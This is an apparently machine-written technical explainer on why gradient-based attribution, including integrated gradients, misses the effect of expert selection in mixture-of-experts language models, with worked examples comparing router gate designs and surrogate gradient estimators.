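# Why gradient-based attribution misses expert selection in mixture-of-experts models, and what that leaves unexplained

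## How a mixture-of-experts layer chooses experts, and what attribution measures

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that uses only a small part of itself to process each piece of text. Like most current language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to score every possible next token. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them.

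Attribution means estimating how much each part of a network or its input mattered for a particular output. The methods that need little compute use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an internal quantity changes slightly. Gradients work reasonably well for the experts that ran, but they have trouble with the choice of experts, because a small enough change almost always leaves the same experts selected.

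The mixture-of-experts layer in current models descends from the sparse layer that Shazeer, Mirhoseini, Maziarz and colleagues described in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Mixture of experts is now the usual design for large models with downloadable parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 ranking of such models, based on blind comparisons by human raters. All seven of the open models it lists above the best dense one are mixtures of experts.

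### One token through one layer

Take a single token partway through the model. Its current state is the residual stream, a running vector $x$ to which every layer adds its output and from which every layer reads. The router is a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by $x$ gives one number per expert, the router score:

$$z = W_r\,x$$

Each score is the dot product of $x$ with that expert's row, so, for rows of similar length, an expert scores high when the residual stream points roughly where its row points. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. This set, $\mathcal{T}$, is the selection. The selected experts run on $x$ and the rest do no work at all, which is where the savings come from. The layer then multiplies each selected expert's output by a gate weight $g_i$ and adds everything to the residual stream. Leaving aside some normalisation steps:

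$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

The last term, the shared expert, exists only in some designs. *Shortcut-connected Expert Parallelism for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes it as a fixed dense block that processes all tokens, so it runs regardless of which experts the router selects.

Each expert is itself a small network. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent truth, writes a typical one as

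$$E_i(x) = W^i_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W^i_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W^i_{\text{up}}\,x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The matrix $W^i_{\text{gate}}$ sits inside the expert and has nothing to do with the gate weight $g_i$.) From outside, the layer looks like a dense one: it reads a vector and adds a vector. The same study found that its accounting of what each layer adds to the residual stream works unchanged on two mixture-of-experts models.

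The gate weights are computed from the router scores with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so its outputs are positive and sum to one. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives the version that takes the softmax over all experts and keeps the top $k$ values unchanged. Shazeer and colleagues first discard the scores outside the top $k$ and take the softmax over the rest, so the weights of the selected experts sum to one. Both versions select the same experts because a softmax preserves the order of the scores.

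Suppose a layer has four experts with router scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and $k = 2$, so experts 1 and 2 run. A softmax over all four experts gives them weights of 0.57 and 0.21, while a softmax over just those two gives 0.73 and 0.27. Expert 3 contributes nothing, although its score is only 0.1 below expert 2's.

Real layers are much wider. The figures below come from Qwen's description of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, which covers the whole Gemma 4 family.

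| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total | 35 billion | 25.2 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 3 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Layers | 40 | 30 |
| Experts to choose from, per layer | 256 | 128 |
| Selected per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen model picks 8 experts from 256, which it can do in about 400 trillion ways, and it does this 40 times for every token. The full list of picks for a token is its route. Gemma's layer differs slightly from the formula above because it also applies a learned scale to each expert and normalises the mixture before adding it to the residual stream (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*).

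The same router scores determine both which experts run and how much each contributes. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) separates these into a discrete selection and continuous weights. A preliminary study in an appendix to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much each matters in Gemma 4. Giving the eight selected experts equal weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 34.4%, while picking the experts at random raised it by 2436%. Random picking is an extreme test, and it doesn't show what happens when the ninth-ranked expert replaces the eighth. According to the same appendix, the router spreads its probability widely, with the eight selected experts holding only about 30% of the softmax total in Gemma 4 and 18% in Qwen3.6, and the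 rest going to experts that don't run.

### From patching to gradients

Attribution explains a single number, often the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for one answer token minus its score for another. Xu and colleagues, for example, use multiple-choice questions and measure the score of the reference answer minus that of the highest-scoring alternative, keeping both tokens fixed throughout. A positive change means the model has moved towards the reference answer, whether or not it chooses that answer.

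We can write the logit difference as a function $f(h)$ of any vector $h$ inside the model, with the rest of the model running as usual. This vector could be a token's embedding (its vector at the input), the residual stream at some layer, or the weighted output of one expert.

The most direct way to find out whether $h$ matters is to replace it with some other vector $h'$, run the model onwards from there, and see what happens to the output. This is activation patching:

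$$\Delta = f(h') - f(h)$$

The replacement might be zero, an average over many texts, or the vector from the same place in a run on a different prompt. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* points out that in a mixture-of-experts model, the last option may not work because the router may send the two prompts to different experts. If expert 17 runs on only one of the prompts, for example, its internals have no counterpart in the other run.

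Patching gives a measurement rather than an estimate, though what it measures depends on the choice of $h'$. Its drawback is cost, since every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the gradient, by pretending that $f$ is a straight line between $h$ and $h'$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (h' - h)\cdot\nabla_h f(h)$$

Here $\nabla_h f(h)$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of $f$ with respect to each entry of $h$ in the original run.

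Gradient times input is an older and simpler score, and it is nearly the same thing. It multiplies each entry of a vector by its slope:

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}$$

The sum of the $A_i$ estimates how much the output would fall if $h$ were replaced with zero. It equals the attribution-patching estimate of the change in output, with the sign reversed.

The reason to accept an estimate is that it takes far less compute than activation patching. For a 100-token prompt, Qwen3.6 selects 8 experts in each of 40 layers, which produces 32,000 expert outputs to score. Activation patching needs a further run for each one. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train these networks, works backwards from the output and computes the gradients for all 32,000 in a single pass, which takes only a few times as much compute as running the model once. Each score is then one dot product.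 Attribution patching also needs replacement vectors, but one extra run on a second prompt can supply many of them. The difference is larger for combinations, because 32,000 outputs form about half a billion pairs. Patching would need a run for each pair, while the straight-line estimate for a pair is the sum of two scores already computed.

People often use gradient scores as a filter. They score every component, which takes little compute, and then patch only the few that look important. A component that wrongly gets a low score is never patched, so its effect can be missed entirely. Xu and colleagues give this as their reason for caring about prediction error. A component that wrongly gets a high score wastes only one patching run.

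### Integrated gradients and completeness

The straight-line assumption fails even in dense models. Suppose $f$ equals $h$ until $h$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $h = 3$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives zero, even though setting $h$ to zero would take the output from 1 to 0. The score misses the entire effect because it uses only the slope at $h = 3$.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), repairs this by averaging the slope over the whole way from a baseline input $x_0$ to the real input $x$. (In this subsection $x$ stands for the input to be explained, which for a language model is the sequence of token embeddings. The baseline is often all zeros.) The attribution to entry $i$ is

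$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1, the right answer.

This is an instance of a general property, completeness: the attributions add up to the total change in the output.

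$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

The identity follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the sum over $i$ of $(x_i - x_{0,i})$ times the slope of $f$ in direction $i$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\alpha$ increases, and integrating that rate along the path gives the total change in $f$. The argument works only if $f$ is smooth enough along the path for its slopes to account for all of that change. Nguyen states this condition explicitly with the identity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that the axioms behind integrated gradients are meant for differentiable models.

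Completeness also gives a check that needs no patching. Add up the attributions, subtract the actual change in output, and take the size of what is left over:

$$\left|\,\sum_i A_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_0)\big)\right|$$

This is the completeness residual. Some of it is numerical error, because in practice the integral is approximated by a sum over $n$ points on the path, each with its own forward and backward pass. For a smooth function, this error shrinks as $n$ grows. A large residual means that the scores do not account for part of the output change, but a small one does not make the explanation right, since scores can add up correctly while crediting the wrong entries.

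### Three questions about an expert

All of these methods assign a number to an expert, and that number is easy to overinterpret. The earlier layer with four experts is an example, here with the gate weights that sum to one, 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose that the outputs of experts 1, 2 and 3, at full weight, would move the logit difference by +1, +2 and −3, and that nothing comes after this layer.

Expert 2 ran with weight 0.27, so it added 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 to the logit difference. Gradient times input, applied to the expert's weighted output, returns exactly this number because the output here is a linear function of what each expert adds. This number measures what expert 2 contributed, given that it was selected.

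Expert 2 ran because its router score of 1.0 beat expert 3's 0.9 for the last place. The 0.54 and the +2 had no bearing on this, since the router computed its scores from the residual stream before any expert produced anything. Explaining the choice therefore requires finding what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream that favoured expert 2's row of the router matrix over expert 3's. Lasy and colleagues work on this question by looking for describable patterns in text that predict which expert a token goes to. Finding such patterns would still not explain how the expert affects the answer.

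The effect of selecting expert 2 depends on which expert would have run instead. If expert 3 had replaced it, the gate weights would have been 0.75 and 0.25, and the layer would have added 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. With expert 2, the layer added 1.27. Choosing expert 2 over expert 3 therefore raised the output by 1.27, more than twice expert 2's own contribution of 0.54. The rest of the increase comes mostly from avoiding the negative contribution expert 3 would have made. A score that covers only the experts that ran leaves this out, because expert 3 never ran. If the alternative had been an expert whose output matched expert 2's, the choice would have made almost no difference, but expert 2's contribution would still have been 0.54.

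A real model has more layers after this one. A replacement changes the residual stream that later routers take as input, so they may also select different experts. The effect of a selection includes those later expert switches, which can raise or lower the logit difference.

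## Which gradients pass through the router and which do not

The residual stream $x$ affects the output of a mixture-of-experts layer in three ways: as the input to the selected experts, through the gate weights and through the selection. To separate these, let $s_i$ be 1 if the router selects expert $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving out the shared expert, the layer adds

$$y = \sum_i s_i\,g_i\,E_i(x)$$

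to the residual stream. The product rule splits its derivative into three sums:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \underbrace{\sum_i s_i\,g_i\,\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial x}}_{\text{contents}} + \underbrace{\sum_i s_i\,E_i\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x}}_{\text{gate weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g_i\,E_i\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x}}_{\text{selection}}$$

The contents term is ordinary backpropagation through the experts that ran, each scaled by its gate weight.

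The gate-weight term passes through the router. By the chain rule, $\partial g_i/\partial x$ is a sum over experts $j$ of $\partial g_i/\partial z_j$ times expert $j$'s row of the router matrix. Earlier parts of the model therefore receive some positive or negative attribution for how they changed the gate weights. The gate's design determines which rows appear in the sum.

The selection term is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the router scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and $k = 2$. The third score can move anywhere below 1.0 and experts 1 and 2 will still run, so the derivative is zero. If the third score were exactly 1.0, experts 2 and 3 would tie, and any increase would select expert 3. The output would jump, so it has no derivative at that point unless the two experts' outputs are equal. Automatic differentiation gives no warning of this. The top-k operation returns the selected weights,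 which carry gradients, and the experts' indices, which are integers and carry none.

Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive a similar split in *ProbMoE* by summing over every possible set of $k$ experts, and note that ordinary training drops the selection part. For attribution, this means that the gradient of a mixture-of-experts model is exactly the gradient of the same model under fixed routing. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they analyse their prediction errors, since natural and fixed routing have the same local derivatives away from ties.

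### What each gate design lets through

The router gets a gradient whenever the gate weights vary with the scores, though researchers sometimes say it has none. *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024) says more carefully that only the selected experts' scores get a gradient, which is correct there because "scores" means the softmax outputs. *Dense Backpropagation Improves Routing for Sparsely-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2024) goes further and claims that when a token is not routed to an expert, that expert's row of the router matrix gets no update from the token. I think this is false for the gate the paper defines, which is a softmax over all the experts.

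The algebra is short. Write $p_j$ for expert $j$'s share in the softmax over all experts. Raising one score increases the denominator that all the shares have in common, so every other share falls: $\partial p_i/\partial z_j = -p_i\,p_j$ for $i \neq j$. Adding this up over the selected experts gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j\,(E_j - y) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran} \\ -\,p_j\,y & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

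An unselected expert's score does get a gradient, but $E_j$ does not appear in it. The gradient reflects only that raising the score shrinks the layer's existing contribution. Two unselected experts with equal shares therefore get equal gradients, even if using one would have corrected the answer and using the other would have made it wrong. Ranking a layer's unselected experts by gradient size reproduces the router's ranking.

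Many models divide the top $k$ shares by their sum, which gives the same weights as a softmax over the selected experts alone. An unselected expert's score then does not appear in the formula for $y$, so the gradient of $y$ with respect to that score is zero. For a selected expert $j$, the gradient is $g_j(E_j - y)$.

When $k = 1$, renormalising gives the single selected expert a weight of 1 whatever its score, so $y = E_j$ and the slope is zero for that expert too. Only in this design does the router get no gradient from the output. The Switch Transformer, an influential model with $k = 1$, avoids the problem by keeping the expert's original softmax share as its weight, as *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (Liu, Gao and Chen, 2023) describes.

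DeepSeek-V3 uses a different gate, which passes each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, then renormalises over the selected experts. It also adds a bias to each expert's sigmoid value when choosing the top $k$, but leaves the bias out of the gate weights. *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes such biases as a replacement for an extra training loss that spreads tokens across experts. The scores of unselected experts get zero gradient, and so do all the biases, including those of the experts that ran. Gradient attribution therefore always gives a bias a score of zero, even when it decides which expert runs.

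| Gate | Slope for an unselected score | Slope for a selected score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all experts | $-p_j\,y$ | $p_j(E_j - y)$ | OLMoE, Switch Transformer |
| Softmax over selected experts, $k > 1$ | 0 | $g_j(E_j - y)$ | Mixtral, Qwen3-MoE |
| Sigmoid, renormalised, with selection bias | 0 | $g_j(1 - \sigma(z_j))(E_j - y)$ | DeepSeek-V3 |

Model developers don't always treat renormalisation as an important decision. OLMoE, an open model that selects 8 of 64 experts, has it off by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation. When a user asked why, in *Reason for norm_topk_prob=false?*, the reply was that the developers had kept a library's default and had not tested the alternative. The same user pointed out that Mixtral renormalises. Together AI's documentation describes Qwen3-MoE as doing so too, and a code comment in ferrum-models, a third-party library,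 describes both models this way. vLLM's *cpu fused moe* documentation lists the scoring function, renormalisation and the correction bias as separate settings, so one can't be inferred from another.

Gemma 4 is a special case because it normalises the whole mixture. Xu and colleagues report that it also normalises its gate probabilities, but even if it didn't, normalising the mixture would cancel almost all of the $-p_j\,y$ effect, because shrinking the mixture before normalising it changes the result very little.

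### A three-expert example

This example reuses the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 with $k = 2$, and the three experts output the numbers 1, 2 and 10. The numbers are invented, and expert 3's output is large to make the effect easy to see. A softmax over all three experts gives shares of 0.588, 0.216 and 0.196. The layer's output is 0.588 × 1 + 0.216 × 2 = 1.02, and its slopes with respect to the three scores are −0.01, +0.21 and −0.20.

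If the third score now rises by 0.11, to 1.01, the gradient predicts that the output will change by −0.20 × 0.11, or about −0.02. But expert 3 overtakes expert 2. The two experts that now run have shares of 0.575 and 0.214, so the output rises by 1.69, to 0.575 × 1 + 0.214 × 10 = 2.71.

With renormalised weights, the output starts at 1.27. The gradient with respect to the third score is exactly zero, so the predicted change is zero, but the output rises by 2.17 to 3.44. With renormalised sigmoid weights and all biases at zero, the predicted change is also zero, but the output rises by 3.63.

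Almost all of the change comes at the tie. When the third score reaches 1.0 in the full-softmax version, experts 2 and 3 both have a gate weight of 0.212, and replacing one with the other moves the output by 0.212 × (10 − 2) = 1.70. The jump at a tie always equals the two experts' shared gate weight times the difference between their outputs. The gradient's prediction is −0.02 whatever expert 3's output is. That would have been about right if expert 3's output had been 2, the same as expert 2's, because there would have been no jump. If expert 3's output had been −10, the overall output would have fallen by 2.58.

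This example has one layer with made-up outputs, so it cannot be used to estimate how large the error is in a real model. It does show that the error can be positive or negative, and that the gradient alone is not enough to tell when the error is large.

### How routers learn anyway

A router can learn to choose between experts even though no gradient contains information about the experts that didn't run. This is partly because of the slope for selected experts, $p_j(E_j - y)$. Training uses this slope to raise the scores of selected experts whose outputs would reduce the loss more than the layer's current output does, and to lower the scores of the other selected experts. An expert whose score keeps falling eventually drops out of the top $k$, and another expert replaces it. No gradient has measured the new expert's usefulness at that point, but it gets gradients of its own once it runs.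 All tokens also use the same router matrix, so the tokens that reach an expert continue to update its row.

Developers deliberately aid this process. According to Liu and colleagues, the Switch Transformer multiplies router scores by random factors during training, so an expert with a slightly lower score is sometimes selected. Many models also add a load-balancing loss, which penalises sending most tokens to a few experts. *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Nahshan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of this directly checks router scores against the model's error on a token.

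Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified layer that picks one expert at random, expert $i$ with probability $p_i$, and outputs $p_i E_i$. Random picking makes the problem smooth. If $L$ is the loss as a function of the layer's output, the average loss is $\sum_i p_i\,L(p_i E_i)$, which has a proper derivative:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i L(p_i E_i)\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}}_{\text{picking differently}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial L(p_i E_i)}{\partial z_j}}_{\text{weighting differently}}$$

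Ordinary training treats the "picking differently" sum as zero. REINFORCE, an older technique, estimates the sum by multiplying the loss from each random pick by the slope of that pick's log-probability. Its estimates are unbiased but very noisy. Liu and colleagues' SparseMixer approximates the difference between $L(p_i E_i)$ and $L(0)$ with a straight line, so it needs only the output of the expert that ran.

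With the simplest such line, the approximation to the missing sum equals the "weighting differently" sum. To that accuracy, ordinary training follows a gradient that points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be, which would partly explain why it works. The argument assumes that experts are picked at random and that the loss is close to linear between zero and the expert's output. The full SparseMixer uses a better approximation, taking the slope at half the expert's output whenever the pick isn't the top-scoring expert. It made training converge up to twice as fast. In three pretraining settings, the Switch Transformer did worse than a dense model when trained with ordinary gradients and better when trained with SparseMixer, so the missing sum seems to matter.

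SparseMixer, however, compares an expert's output with a layer output of zero. This is the wrong baseline for attributing a choice, because if the router had not chosen that expert, another would have run.

### Straight-through gradients

Other training methods do try to bring in the experts that didn't run. The best known is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass runs as usual, with top-k selection. The backward pass then pretends that the selection step did nothing, as if every expert had run with its softmax share as its weight. This makes $\partial y/\partial p_j$ equal to $E_j$ for every expert, and the slope for any score becomes

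$$p_j\,(E_j - \bar{y}), \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i p_i\,E_i \ \text{ over all experts}$$

In the example, $\bar{y}$ is 2.98, so the slope for expert 3 is 0.196 × (10 − 2.98) = 1.37. Raising the score by 0.11 gives a predicted change of +0.15. The prediction now has the right sign, but it is about a tenth of the actual change of 1.69.

The estimate is so small because it describes a layer in which expert 3 was already running at a weight of 0.196, which then rose to 0.214. In the real layer, the weight went from 0 to 0.214. Averaging the estimate over more points between the two scores doesn't help, because the average converges to 0.16, the change in the all-expert layer.

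The straight-through estimate is also wrong when the selected experts stay the same. If the third score rises by 0.09 instead of 0.11, expert 3 stays just below expert 2 and the output falls by 0.02, as the ordinary gradient predicts. The straight-through estimate predicts a rise of 0.12. Its prediction is nearly the same in both cases because the formula doesn't include the selection margin, the distance from the score to the threshold, which determines whether the selection changes.

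The drawback is that every expert has to run. DenseMixer, a method for fine-tuning existing models, runs all the experts for every token, and Zhao and colleagues found that it used far more memory than any other method they measured. (Their formula for the gradient has an additional term for selected experts, but reduces to the formula above for unselected ones.) On Qwen3.6, running all 256 experts instead of 8 means 32 times as much expert computation. That is too much for a training run of trillions of tokens, but probably acceptable for explaining a single prompt.

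### Filling in the missing outputs with averages

Default MoE, the method in Panda and colleagues' 2025 paper, avoids running the extra experts by storing a typical output for each one. At each training step, it

- runs the top $k$ experts for every token, as usual
- averages each expert's outputs over the tokens that reached it
- blends this average into a running average, $\hat{E}_i \leftarrow \beta\,\hat{E}_i + (1-\beta)\,\overline{E_i}$, where $\beta$ controls how slowly it changes
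- uses $\hat{E}_i$ in place of the missing output for every token that did not reach expert $i$

The substitute outputs enter the forward pass as well as the gradient, each weighted by its expert's softmax share. The method stores one vector per expert, which adds about 0.03% to the parameter count. It slowed training by 1.85% for a model with 2 billion parameters and by 0.18% for one with 7 billion. After 320 billion tokens of training, the smaller model averaged 43.4 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 42.2 under ordinary top-k training.

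In the three-expert example, the predicted change depends on expert 3's average output. It is +0.03 if that average is 3 and slightly negative if the average is 1, with the sign changing at about 1.27. The estimate does not depend on the 10 that expert 3 would have produced for this token.

Panda and colleagues argue that the gradient error is zero in expectation because each expert's deviations from its mean output average to zero. But the running average covers tokens that the router sent to the expert, while the missing outputs belong to tokens it sent elsewhere, and the expert may well behave differently on those. Even if the averages were right, an error that cancels over a batch of training tokens doesn't cancel when there is only one token to explain.

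Their 2024 workshop version used a more specific substitute, estimating expert $i$'s output for a token by averaging over tokens routed to both expert $i$ and one of the token's own selected experts. This assumes that tokens with similar selections are similar. With $k = 2$, the method matched the validation perplexity of ordinary training with $k = 3$ (18.55 against 18.56). This kind of substitute looks more promising for attribution than one global average, although it is still an average over other tokens.

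To apply either method to an existing model, researchers would first have to collect the averages by running the model on a large amount of text. They would also have to keep the averages out of the forward pass, because otherwise they would be explaining the output of a modified model.

### Gradients of a randomised selection

ProbMoE, the estimator from Zhao and colleagues, replaces the deterministic choice of experts with a random one during training. A sigmoid turns each router score into a probability that the expert is selected. The method then restricts the choice to sets of exactly $k$ experts and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. In the example, the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Each training step samples one set and runs its experts.

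For the backward pass, the method computes each expert's marginal $m_j$, the total probability of the sets that contain it. Here the marginals are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55. Listing all the sets would be hopeless with 256 experts, so an algorithm goes through the experts one at a time and keeps a table of the probability of having picked 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $k$ of them so far. This takes a number of steps proportional to the number of experts times $k$. The gradient then treats the marginals as if they had been the selection:

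$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} \approx \sum_j E_j\left(m_j\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} + p_j\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial z_i}\right)$$

Summed over all three experts, this predicts a change of +0.12 in the example. That is close to the change in the randomised layer's average output, which rises by about 0.13. But the model being explained isn't randomised at inference, and its output rises by 1.69.

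The formula includes every expert's output, but the published algorithm keeps only the sampled experts' weights and runs only those experts, which keeps ProbMoE nearly as fast as ordinary training. If the sample is {1, 2}, the same pair that ordinary routing selects, expert 3's terms disappear and the prediction is about −0.03, which again has the wrong sign. Over many training steps, the sampling makes up for this because expert 3 runs in 55% of samples.

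| Estimator (softmax over all experts) | Outputs needed for this token | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Experts 1 and 2 | −0.02 |
| Straight-through | All three | +0.15 |
| Default MoE, if expert 3 averages 3 | Experts 1 and 2 | +0.03 |
| Default MoE, if expert 3 averages 1 | Experts 1 and 2 | −0.005 |
| ProbMoE, full formula | All three | +0.12 |
| ProbMoE, after sampling experts 1 and 2 | Experts 1 and 2 | −0.03 |
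| Actual change | | +1.69 |

### Whether any of these would work for attribution

None of the papers behind these estimators tests them as attribution methods. They test whether models train better, which is weak evidence about whether a gradient is accurate. For example, in Zhao and colleagues' results for fine-tuning Qwen1.5-MoE on school mathematics problems, freezing the router so that it received no gradient gave a score of 53.4, about the same as ordinary router gradients and ProbMoE, which both scored 53.3. DenseMixer scored 55.0. The differences were larger on OLMoE, where the frozen router scored 44.9 and ProbMoE 50.2.

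The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in the ProbMoE paper's appendix, on a synthetic layer with 10 experts and $k = 5$, small enough to compute the exact gradient over all 252 possible selections. The average error, measured as cosine distance, was 0.097 for ProbMoE and 0.135 for DenseMixer, with a lot of variation around both. Cosine distance compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, so an estimate ten times too small would get the same score as one of the right size. The exact gradient was also that of the randomised layer, so even a perfect score would not show how well the estimator predicts an expert switch in a deterministic model.

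A more basic reason to doubt that these surrogates are the right tool is that the two that come closest in the example both need expert 3's actual output. Once someone has run expert 3 on the token, they can swap in its output and compute the layer's new output exactly, without a derivative. They still don't know how that new output affects the rest of the model. They can estimate this by multiplying the change in the layer's output by the ordinary gradient of the later layers, but that gradient also holds every later selection fixed.

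## Why integrating gradients along a path still misses expert switches

A single gradient describes the model at one point, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradients at many points between a baseline and the real input. The router can make a fresh selection at each point. If expert 3 replaces expert 2 partway along, some of the gradients come from a model running expert 2 and the rest from a model running expert 3. The average covers both but still misses the effect of exchanging them.

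Integrating gradients along the path still misses the switch because each gradient is only a slope. The samples before the switch measure how fast the output changes while expert 2 runs, and those after it measure the same for expert 3. Neither group measures the gap between the two experts' outputs at the switch. Integration worked for the earlier example of a function that rises and then goes flat because the rise took up a third of the path, where sample points could land on it, whereas a switch takes up no length.

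### Slopes plus jumps

Xu and colleagues make this precise. Let $f(t)$ be the output at a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, and suppose the path crosses $m$ switches. Write $D_j$ for the jump at switch $j$, meaning the output just after the switch minus the output just before it. The total change is the integral of the slope plus the sum of the jumps:

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + D_1 + D_2 + \cdots + D_m$$

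To prove the formula, we cut the path at the switches. Within each piece the selections stay the same and $f$ is smooth, so the integral of the slope equals the value at the end of the piece minus the value at its start. At a switch, $f$ jumps, so the next piece starts from a different value than the one where the previous piece ended. The integrals therefore add up to $f(1) - f(0)$ minus the total of these jumps, and adding the jumps back gives the formula. The argument assumes finitely many switches, none at either end of the path, and bounded slopes and curvature between them.

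Sampling more points along the path doesn't help. Each point adds the slope there, multiplied by the step size, to the sum. Because the slopes are bounded, the contributions from points next to a switch shrink to zero along with the others as the steps get smaller. The sum therefore converges to the integral of the slope, which excludes the jumps at switches. Xu and colleagues prove this for a version that adds a second-derivative term, which shrinks in proportion to the step size. The result is consistent with their experiments on predicting expert replacements, where going from 5 steps to 20 barely reduced the error.

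*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, states in its main text that completeness holds for any function that is "differentiable almost everywhere". A mixture-of-experts model meets this condition because it has a gradient everywhere except where router scores tie. But a footnote adds that the function must also be continuous everywhere, which the model is not.

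Dense networks aren't smooth everywhere either. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) points out that common components such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, have points with no derivative. But the ReLU's value doesn't jump where its slope changes abruptly, so its jump term is zero and completeness still holds.

The original paper also recommends checking that the attributions roughly add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, and using more steps if they don't. This is good advice for a dense model, but if the path crosses expert switches, the attributions may not add up however many steps are used.

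Jumps can also cancel. If one switch raises the output by 3 and a later one lowers it by 3, the attributions still add up correctly but give no credit to either switch, because the completeness residual measures only the net jump.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a model has a single input $x$ and two experts. When $x$ is below 0.6, the first expert runs and the model outputs $x$. Otherwise, the second expert runs and the model outputs $x + 3$. The output goes from 0 at a baseline of $x = 0$ to 4 at the real input of $x = 1$.

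The slope is 1 on both sides of the switch, so the average slope is 1 and integrated gradients gives $x$ an attribution of 1, whether it uses ten steps or a million. This leaves out the jump of 3 at 0.6.

With only one input, the attribution is easy to correct. We could find the switch by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, run the model there with each expert selection, and add the difference between the two outputs, which is 3, to the attribution of $x$. With several inputs, we would also have to decide how to divide the 3 among them.

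*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) solves a version of this problem for credit-scoring models, which often combine neural networks with decision trees. A decision tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold. The method splits the function along the path into a smooth part and a part made only of jumps. It applies ordinary integrated gradients to the smooth part and assigns each jump to the input whose threshold the path crossed. The paper proves that this is the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms.

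The proof requires every boundary to be perpendicular to an input axis, as a threshold on income is, but a router's boundaries don't meet this requirement. Experts 2 and 3 tie where the residual stream has the same dot product with both of their rows in the router matrix. Those points form a slanted plane, and nearly every entry of the residual stream affects which side of it an input falls on. In the space of token embeddings, the boundary is curved because the earlier layers are nonlinear.

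For a slanted boundary, Merrill and colleagues suggest assigning the jump along the direction perpendicular to it, but say that their proof doesn't cover this case. The suggestion is risky because it can give credit to an input that didn't change. Suppose a switch happens when $2a + b$ passes 1.8. The perpendicular direction is (2, 1), so $a$ gets two thirds of the jump and $b$ gets one third. That seems reasonable if both inputs rise from 0 to 1. But if only $a$ rises and $b$ stays at 0, $b$ still gets a third of the credit for a switch that $a$ alone caused, which breaks one of the paper's own axioms.

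Weighting each input by how far it moved would fix this case. In a deep model, though, a switch in an early layer changes the residual stream abruptly, so selections in later layers may change at exactly the same point on the path. The measured jump then combines the effects of several selections.

### Fixed routing makes the sums work by changing the question

The other way to avoid the missing 3 is to prevent the switch. Fixed routing records the selections made on the real input and reuses them along the whole path. In the example, the expert that runs at $x = 1$ now runs at every point on the path, so the output is always $x + 3$.

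| | Natural routing | Fixed routing |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, $x = 0$ | 0 | 3 |
| Output at the real input, $x = 1$ | 4 | 4 |
| Change in output | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness residual | 3 | 0 |

The attribution is 1 in both columns, but the starting value has changed. The 3 that was missing from the attributions is now part of the baseline output, which the attributions don't have to account for.

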